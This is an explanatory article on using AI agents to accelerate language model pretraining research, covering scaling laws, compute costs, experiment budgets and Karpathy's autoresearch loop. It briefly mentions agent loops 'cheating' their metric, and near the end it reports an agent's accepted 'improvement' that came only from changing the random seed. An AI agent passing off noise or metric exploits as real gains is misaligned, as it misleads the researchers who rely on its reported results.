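# Can AI agents speed up language model pretraining research?

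## What pretraining is and what its researchers do

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building one. Developers start with a network whose internal numbers are random and train it to predict the next piece of text across a collection of trillions of words. Pretraining researchers look for ways to train a more capable model with the same processors, or an equally capable one with fewer. Their work is slow and expensive because the only sure way to find out whether an idea helps is to train a model with it. Developers have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are themselves language models.

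### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a set vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries or more. A separate piece of software called a tokeniser, which developers fix before training starts, splits the text into these tokens. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have over a trillion. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable, and repeats the process on more text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

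The standard measure of success is the loss, and lower is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens of text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits, or 1.39 in the natural-logarithm units that most papers use. A model that has learned nothing and gives 50,000 tokens equal probability has a loss of about 10.8 in natural-logarithm units.

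Loss per token can't be compared between models with different tokenisers, because the tokenisers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the text (an English letter takes one byte). If a model's loss is 3 bits per token and a token covers 4 bytes on average, it scores 0.75 bits per byte. This measure is not quite fair either, although van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, present it as a fair way to compare models with different tokenisers, and most of the field agrees. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored models that had learned nothing, which should tie, and found that a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text. They also examined 85 versions of one network that differed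 in their tokenisers, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks. The problem does not arise between runs that share a tokeniser.

Changing the training data can also make the loss misleading. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, gives the example of Wikipedia. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token in Wikipedia text is easier to predict, but the model is not necessarily more capable. Researchers therefore also check benchmarks.

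Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful: developers train it on examples of instructions and good answers, tune it to people's preferences, and reward it for answers that software can verify, such as code that compiles. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as laying the foundation of knowledge and post-training as shaping reasoning, coding and the following of instructions. It also notes that the stages of post-training optimise losses on different scales, so researchers have no common measure that is quick to compute for ranking two attempts. Pretraining has one, which makes it a natural place to try automation. The border between the two is blurry, and Hugging Face, for example, ran a "mid-training" stage in between.

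### Compute and the scaling law

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The count is a total, not a speed. For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule of thumb in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule ignores some smaller computations, including one that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. By this rule, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained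 on 11 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

More compute lowers the loss, and it does so predictably enough for a formula. The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the results of many runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they recovered from one of the original plots and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.35, B = 2,085 and β = 0.37. With these exponents, doubling the model size or the amount of text reduces the corresponding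 term by only a little over a fifth.

Researchers can use the formula to decide whether to spend a fixed compute budget on training a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a given C. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, most of which they trained on around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

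They then tested the advice. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and had seen 300 billion tokens. For about the same compute they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, with 67.6% against 60.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The refitted formula shows where the gain came from:

| Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
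|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.999 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and minimising over N gives the best split between parameters and tokens, which occurs where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Since α and β are nearly equal, the ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. The ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70, which was inconsistent with the ratio they used for Chinchilla itself. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to fitting software that had stopped too early.

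"Optimal" here refers only to training. A company that expects many users often trains a smaller model for far longer than is optimal under the rule, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### From proposal to full-scale run

Most current models track each token's position in the text with a method called RoPE, which rotates the model's internal vectors at a fixed set of frequencies. *LeRoPE* (2026), for example, proposes learning those frequencies during training.

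The researcher first writes the change into a baseline, a recipe that already trains well, and keeps everything else the same, including the data and, as nearly as possible, the number of parameters. If two things change at once and the loss falls, the researcher cannot tell which change caused it.

Researchers next do a proxy run, a training run small enough to repeat often. Some proxy runs keep the intended model and cut the data. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran some tests with the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. Other proxy runs shrink the model too. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on a machine with eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) and uses roughly one seven-hundredth of the compute of the full-scale run.

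The researcher then compares the final loss with the baseline's. Two runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) puts this noise at about 0.1% of the loss and advises ignoring smaller differences.

If the change passes this test, the researcher repeats the comparison on increasingly large models, because a gain in a small model may vanish in a large one. Hugging Face rejects a change that hurts at small scale, but tests one that helps for longer before accepting it. If a change keeps helping, the researcher adds it to the baseline, and the next idea has to improve on the new version. Eventually the team freezes the recipe and starts the full-scale run, which it usually has the budget to do only once. Developing SmolLM3 took over 100 of these smaller experiments.

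### The compute multiplier

A drop in loss of 0.02 means little to anyone outside the project, so researchers convert it into compute. A compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. He says leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10.

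To measure a compute multiplier, researchers train the baseline at several sizes, plot loss against compute, and read off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the new method. Small multipliers are easy to miss. Under the refitted scaling law, a multiplier of 1.2 would lower the loss of Hugging Face's standard proxy run by only about 0.02, or 0.8%. That is several times the noise, but a modest flaw in the comparison could hide the improvement or make one appear where there is none.

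Multiplying the multipliers of separate improvements also doesn't reliably give their combined gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a set of well-known improvements one by one and then together. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the measured gain from the whole set was only 7.9. They also found that a multiplier can depend on scale, so they define it as a function of compute instead of a single number. Ten improvements with multipliers of 1.1 each are therefore weak evidence of a combined gain of 2.6.

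### The surrounding work, and what an agent can take on

Much of the work is outside this path. Researchers collect the training text, remove menus and duplicates, filter it, and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. They also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the size of each correction step. Engineers write kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. During a long run, people watch for sudden jumps in the loss and for failing machines; Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens. Someone also has to decide which ideas get processors. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to list the tasks of AI research and included more than sixty.

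Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. A language model alone only produces text. To make it an agent, developers add a harness, which is ordinary code that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the output so that it can choose its next step. This loop can go on for hours or days without a person intervening at each step. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built for post-training research, each agent has a coding workspace on a machine with eight GPUs. It reads earlier results, writes training programs and starts jobs with a typed command. Separate software runs the jobs and scores the models, and the agents cannot alter the scoring.

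A team can give an agent any job that consists of reading and writing text or code and produces a result the agent can read. That covers most of the list, including writing a change, running and comparing proxy runs, tuning hyperparameters, building data filters, rewriting kernels, and watching logs, but not replacing a broken processor. An agent can also recommend which idea deserves next month's compute, though people still make that decision. Agents may still need supervision, depending on the job. Epoch AI grades tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, through 3, where it does large chunks under close direction, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI describes these grades as quite subjective.

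### Two senses of "faster"

Hugging Face says iteration speed is what consistently sets successful training teams apart. But an agent may help a team run more experiments per week without increasing how much the team improves its models in that time.

Suppose a team has ten eight-GPU machines for experiments, and its standard proxy run occupies one of them for a day and a half. The machines can finish about 47 runs a week. If the researchers run only 20 because writing and checking code takes up their days, an agent that writes the code could more than double the number of experiments. Faster coding can't raise the number above 47. For that, the team would need more research compute (processor time for experiments), shorter runs or more efficient training code.

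Improvement per week depends on what the runs test. It is best measured by the compute multiplier of the changes that make it into the full-scale run. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that this kind of progress was perhaps fourfold a year, or just under 3% a week. Doubling the number of experiments won't raise that rate if the extra runs only test minor variations on a weak idea, and better ideas could raise it without any extra runs. The question is therefore how much agents can raise the rate of improvement when computing power is limited and people still choose what to pursue.

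## What a pretraining project costs

### Pricing the full-scale run

A team can work out roughly what a full-scale run will cost before it rents a single GPU. Suppose it wants a model with 70 billion parameters and has 15 trillion tokens of text. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives the compute:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The team then needs to know how much of this one GPU can do in an hour. Most published estimates use Nvidia's H100 as their unit, and an H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second. Training never reaches the peak, because a GPU often has to wait for numbers from its memory or from other GPUs. The share of the peak that a run does achieve is its utilisation. At 40%, an H100 gets through about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, that comes to about $8.8 million. As one formula:

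cost = 6ND / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

| Change to the example | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 5.9 million | $11.8 million |
| Utilisation of 20% | 8.8 million | $17.7 million |
| Price of $2.74 an hour | 4.4 million | $12.1 million |
| Half the parameters | 2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Twice the parameters | 8.8 million | $17.7 million |
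| Twice the parameters and twice the text | 17.7 million | $35.4 million |

An engineer who raises utilisation from 30% to 40% cuts the bill by a quarter, the same saving as a compute multiplier of 1.33. The 40% in the example above is on the generous side. Meta's model card for Llama 3 (2024) lists 6.4 million H100-hours for a nearly identical run, with 70 billion parameters and just over 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 28% utilisation.

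The $2 rate is out of date. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The chip's rental price rose by 22% in the month to early September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), even though it came out in 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were reportedly renting old ones instead.

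The team in the example trains its model on about ten times the compute-optimal amount of text for a model of that size. For the same $8.8 million, it could train a model of about 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. The refitted scaling law predicts a loss only 0.01 lower for the larger model, which would cost about three times as much to run.

### Published and estimated costs

The best-known published figure is for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts its training at 2.79 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the smaller number goes in the formula. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute of the example. Many people took the $5.6 million for the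 cost of developing the model, but it excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek had stated, earlier research and test runs.

The disclosures of 2026, by contrast, cover whole companies and don't show what any one model cost. Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing lists compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

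Outsiders therefore have to estimate the cost of frontier runs. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI multiplied the size of the cluster by the duration of the run and the rental price, instead of using the formula, because it had better evidence about the machines than about the FLOP. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. The estimate of the cluster's size came partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, the high ends $1.2 billion, and values near the middle about $390 million. These figures exclude OpenAI's preparatory trial runs.

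Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute so far is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 150 times the worked example. At the example's utilisation, that much compute would cost $1.3 billion at $2 per H100-hour and $1.8 billion at $2.74. These figures are a conversion into familiar units rather than an estimate of what OpenAI spent, because OpenAI used newer GPUs and because reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, gets less out of each GPU than pretraining does. GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest run, since about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

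### Why experiments can cost more than the full-scale run

Running 100 tests, each with 1% of the full-scale run's compute, costs as much as the run itself. A test of that size is reasonable. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it means training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens, which costs about $88,000 at the example's prices.

Teams reach such totals easily because most ideas fail, a small gain needs repeat runs to separate it from seed noise (the small differences between otherwise identical runs), and a gain at one size needs checking at the next. Here is an invented but plausible programme for the same model, with costs as shares of the full-scale run:

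| Stage | Runs | Compute per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test of each idea | 200 | 0.1% | 20% |
| Two repeats of the 50 best | 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tests on larger models | 40 | 1% | 40% |
| Rehearsals of the combined recipe | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| All stages | 345 | | 120% |

The programme costs $10.6 million, which is more than the model costs. Three quarters of that is spent on the 45 largest runs, so rejecting weak ideas early saves more than making their tests cheaper. An agent that proposed and coded another 200 ideas would add only $1.8 million in first tests, but if those ideas were as good as the first 200, the later stages would cost more too.

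The share of compute that goes to experiments rather than the final training run varies widely between projects. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports that SmolLM3 used 161,280 GPU-hours for experiments and debugging and 276,480 for the main run, a ratio of a little over one to two. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors, that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that went to the final runs of the models it released, so the rest cost about nine times as much as those runs.

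The $5 billion total depends on an assumption about research compute. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024. The final runs are then about 10% of the total. They would be 8% if the cost was spread over three years, and 12% if it was not spread at all. The share is small in every case, and the final runs would have had to cost five times the estimate to make up half the total.

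In March 2026 a newer breakdown added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their compute spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, set that spending against the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
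|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

They expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively less on experiments, since such companies can copy what already works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. With only three companies and such wide error bars, the estimates can show that final runs take a minority of the money, but not how that share changes with a company's position relative to the frontier.

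The other 90% of OpenAI's budget covered pretraining experiments, but also synthetic training text, basic research, reinforcement learning and models that OpenAI never released. These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP would be higher, because experiments use GPUs less efficiently, with jobs crashing and machines sitting idle between them. If final runs took 10% of the money at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

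With this split, most of the compute goes to work that agents could take part in. The final run uses only a tenth of the budget, and better experiments could improve how much of the rest is spent.

### Salaries and agent tokens

Staff used to be a larger part of the cost, but compute now accounts for more of it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Energy made up only 2% to 6%. In 2025 Anthropic had expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to research and development compute and $2.7 billion to serving users, which leaves $2.9 billion, or 30%, for salaries and everything else. The comparison is loose, since the 2025 figures come from press reports of company projections and may not count shares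 granted to staff.

Whether researcher time or compute costs more in a single experiment depends on the experiment's size. At an assumed $500,000 a year, a researcher costs about $2,000 per working day. Hugging Face's standard proxy run takes 288 GPU-hours, or about $790 at $2.74 an hour, so a day of the researcher's time preparing and analysing it costs more than twice as much as the run. For a test at 1% of the full-scale run in the worked example, the same day's work still costs $2,000, but the compute costs about $121,000.

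An agent charges by the token. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million tokens that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, with 90% off for text that the provider has stored from an earlier step. Agents benefit a lot from the discount because they reread their own history at every step. Suppose that an agent reads 20 million tokens while it prepares and analyses one proxy run, nine tenths of them at the discount, and writes half a million. The bill is $63:

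- $18 for the discounted reading
- $20 for the rest of the reading
- $25 for the writing

The $63 of tokens is a small fraction of the cost of either the researcher's day or the proxy run. Agents therefore save the most money on small experiments, where labour is the main cost. Labour is a small part of the cost of large experiments, so an agent has to justify its cost there by choosing better runs or preventing failed ones. There is also a lower limit on experiment size, because for a test that takes one GPU an hour, $63 of tokens costs over twenty times as much as the compute.

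That limit should fall quickly. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Teams that always move to the newest model will save less.

### What limits the supply of compute

Anyone can rent eight GPUs, but renting several thousand for three months is much harder. In the short run, offering more money mostly takes GPUs away from another customer.

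Chip production sets the first limit. The shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit), not in processor dies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By May 2026 memory made up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Frontier runs can keep outgrowing the chip supply only by lasting longer, using chips more efficiently or taking a larger share of them, and none of these can continue indefinitely.

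Chips also need a data centre, and one that draws a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Land is relatively easy to obtain. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies the scarce inputs as a large power connection, permits, equipment and a builder with projects already under way. Anthropic is expanding through data centres at five sites with several developers, so that construction can proceed in parallel.

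Researchers then compete with the company's own customers for the finished machines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the number of tokens the world's hardware can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. The estimate is informal, and supply and demand are hard to compare directly, but it is consistent with rising GPU rental prices. When a company uses a GPU to test a new optimiser, it gives up money it could earn now by serving customers, and the test may never earn any.

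Within research, pretraining competes for GPU time with reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of it because the model has to write long answers before the software can score them. Writing text one token at a time leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about its utilisation. At 10%, each FLOP costs four times as much as in the worked example.

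### Money, processors and calendar time

When researchers complain that they lack compute, the cause may be a shortage of money, of processors or of time, and the remedies differ.

A university group that can't raise $8.8 million is limited by money rather than by the supply of GPUs. Cheaper experiments help such a group directly, and so does any agent that costs less than the GPU-hours it saves.

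Money is mostly not what limits the leading companies. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Anthropic is only one company, and two much larger firms, Google and Broadcom, had guaranteed most of the debt, so this is weak evidence about the whole industry. Still, the lenders on the largest loan, $34.5 billion for Google's own AI chips, agreed to pay it out in about 16 stages over more than a year, as the hardware arrives.

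A company with money can still be short of processors. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term capacity, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The company paid well above the prices of multi-year contracts for this capacity to have the machines sooner. An agent can ease this kind of shortage by raising utilisation or by stopping runs that are not worth finishing. It is harder to say how far extra research labour, human or automated, can substitute for missing processors.

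Calendar time can run short even when a team has both. The worked example takes 90 days on 2,048 GPUs. On 8,192 GPUs it would take 22 or 23 days for the same money, but only if utilisation stays at 40%, which gets harder as more GPUs have to exchange results. Frontier developers still wait months, even with much larger clusters. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs of that generation would take about three and a half months to perform Epoch AI's estimated number of FLOP.

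A long project also risks falling behind as better chips and methods arrive. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Competition can shorten a project further. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's partly because market pressure left too little time to scale up the newer post-training methods.

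Experiments run into the same limit when each depends on the last. Ten proxy runs of a day and a half each take 15 days back to back, even if more GPUs are available. If a researcher takes half a day on average to notice that a run has ended and start the next, the series takes nearly 20 days. An agent that works through the night can save those extra days, but to get below 15 the team has to shorten the runs or find tests to run in parallel.

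## Running training experiments with an agent

The simplest way to use an agent in pretraining research is to have it repeat a short cycle: change the training code, train a small model, compare the score, and keep or undo the change. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this cycle popular with *autoresearch*, a program he released in March 2026 that needs only one GPU.

### The autoresearch cycle

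The program has three files that matter. The first, prepare.py, supplies the training text and the evaluation code, and Karpathy tells the agent not to change it. The agent may change anything in train.py, which contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that uses errors to correct the model's parameters). Only the human edits program.md, which contains instructions in ordinary English.

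A night's work goes like this, according to Karpathy's notes and a walkthrough by vibecodehq:

1. The agent reads the files, checks that the data is there and starts a results log.
2. It trains the unmodified model, which has about 50 million parameters, to get a baseline score.
3. It makes a change to train.py.
4. It trains the new version for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up.
5. The evaluation code measures the new version's bits per byte.
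6. If the score is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It logs the result and returns to step 3.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour and 100 a night, each using about 23 cents of GPU time.

One overnight run lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, or 2.8%. Karpathy also let an agent work for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his small open language model. The agent ran about 700 experiments, of which about 20 gave real improvements, according to freeCodeCamp. Some of these were repairs, such as adding a missing scaling factor to the attention code, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. They reduced the time to match GPT-2, a 2019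 model from OpenAI, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. A second round reduced it to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog. On the same hardware, that amounts to a compute multiplier of 1.12 after the first round and 1.22 after both.

Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw this as little more than AutoML, older software that automatically runs many experiments to find good settings. The main difference is that AutoML usually chooses from options people have listed in advance, whereas the agent can rewrite any line of train.py.

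### How long to train, and how many runs at once

Karpathy fixed the training time at five minutes so that any two runs on the same machine are comparable, whatever the agent changed. A change that makes the code faster counts as an improvement because the model trains on more text in that time. A change that helps the model learn more from each token but slows training counts as an improvement only if the gain outweighs the effect of training on less text. Results from different GPUs can't be compared, however.

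Fixing the number of FLOPs instead makes results comparable across machines and separates better learning from faster code. But it hides slowdowns, because two methods can need the same number of operations while one runs at half the utilisation and takes twice as long. A team that fixes FLOPs should therefore also record the time.

A short run favours changes that help early in training. Five minutes on an H100 at 40% utilisation is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one fifty-millionth of the compute in the 70-billion-parameter example. The New Guard, a personal account, describes an agent that got slightly better results by switching off weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. The penalty does little in a run too short to repeat any text, but it may well matter in a long one. Karpathy's agent, by contrast, improved its results by adding weight decay to one group of parameters.

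Autoresearch runs one experiment at a time, so it tests each change on top of the changes it has already kept. With eight GPUs, an agent could test eight changes against the same baseline at once. It would then have to test the changes that helped together, because their combined gain is rarely as large as the product of their separate gains.

Running several agents in parallel also adds less variety than you might expect. Zhou and colleagues gave four copies of one model a shared record and let each keep several jobs going. Within an hour all four were building on the same public dataset, and they tested few alternatives afterwards. Using different models doesn't guarantee variety either. In *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), the chip company Cerebras gave two OpenAI models six hours each on the same H100. Both found the same main improvement, which was to start reducing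 the learning rate (the size of each correction) earlier in the run. They differed more in how much GPU time they wasted. The loop accepted 67% of GPT-5.4's changes and 17% of those from Codex-Spark, a faster model that proposed nearly twice as many. Rejected runs took up 20 minutes of GPT-5.4's six hours and two hours of Codex-Spark's. The accepted changes include some that left the score unchanged.

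### Stopping poor runs, or not starting them

A loop can save time by ending poor runs early. Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026), in *AutoResearch-RL*, added this to autoresearch. Every 30 seconds, their software fits a curve to the loss so far:

L(t) = a·t^(−b) + c

Here t is the time since the start, and a, b and c are constants that the software fits to the run. The software extends the curve to the five-minute mark and stops the run if the predicted result is clearly worse than the best on record. It stopped 54% of runs, on average after 38% of their allotted time.

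Jain and colleagues report a 2.4-fold gain in sample efficiency over the same loop without early stopping. The stopping rule itself allowed only 1.35 times as many experiments per hour. They credit the rest of the gain to the agent, which they trained during the search to improve its proposals, but they show no measurement that accounts for the difference.

Other numbers in the paper don't fit together either. If a share p of runs stops after a fraction m of the time, a loop completes 1/(1 − p(1 − m)) times as many runs, which is 1.5 times as many here. But the overnight search completed 101 experiments in about eight hours, only five more than the 96 five-minute runs that would fit without early stopping. The starting score was 2.847 bits per byte, nearly three times Karpathy's. Early stopping must save some time, but this paper is poor evidence of how much.

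The method can also reject good changes. Many recipes keep the learning rate high for most of the run and then lower it, which makes the loss fall quickly. A curve fitted to the middle of such a run doesn't predict that fall.

An agent can save more by skipping experiments it predicts will fail. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a language model a description of a training set-up and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the gain. They checked its predictions against 2,653 finished experiments that had used about 172,000 H100-hours. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and 0 if it is no better than chance. The correlation averaged 0.51 over five set-ups when the model relied on general knowledge, and 0.77 when it could also read the records of earlier experiments in the same set-up.

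Wang and colleagues then simulated a search on a model with 100 million parameters. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new candidates and selected three to run. With 244 earlier records from the same set-up, the best change it found was 15.8% better than the best it found without any records. With records from other set-ups, it was 11.6% better.

These percentages understate the value of prediction because the baseline is a language model that already guesses well. In a one-round test on the same setup, three random picks out of 16 fell short of the best candidate by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. The model's picks fell short by 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them, so most of the improvement over random picks came from the model's general knowledge.

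However, each experiment in that set-up took about 18 GPU-hours, so the 244 in the record used about ten times as much compute as the 24-run search they improved. It makes sense for a team to save its old results, including the failures, and let the predictor read them, but not to run experiments just to build a record.

### How the metric steers the search

The agent keeps any change that lowers the chosen metric, so a poor metric leads to a poor model even if every comparison is sound. Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, wanted small models that work well as coding agents, and trained them from random weights on 1.76 million recorded sessions of such agents. A session contains the agent's commands and the terminal's output, and the ordinary loss covers both. Chai had found earlier that when he computed perplexity, another form of the loss, over whole sessions, models with lower perplexity did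 worse on a test of command-line work. The cause was the terminal output, which a working agent has to read but never has to write. The loss on the commands alone ranked the models correctly.

For the new search, Chai therefore measured bits per byte only on the commands and edits that agents wrote in 495 sessions from code repositories absent from training. He tested models on complete software tasks only after the search ended. A model with about 905 million parameters trained with the resulting recipe solved 34 of 91 tasks, against 25 for a standard recipe. With one attempt per task, the gap could be partly luck, but the new recipe was ahead at all four model sizes. The new recipe also used a different network design and tokeniser, and Chai ran no parallel search with the ordinary metric, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the metric.

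### When luck looks like progress

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect. If seed noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of the 100 will on average look about 2.5σ better than the baseline. Each change has a 0.6% chance of looking at least that good, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 46%. The expected false gain from picking the best result grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.5σ for 10 to 3.2σ for 1,000.

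If σ is 0.1% of the loss, the luckiest change with no real effect in autoresearch would appear to gain 0.0025 bits per byte. Karpathy's overnight run gained 0.028, so luck can't explain most of the gain, though it could explain some of the smaller steps. In a Hacker News thread started by simonpure, a reader noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published plot came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The new seed did not help in a later run.

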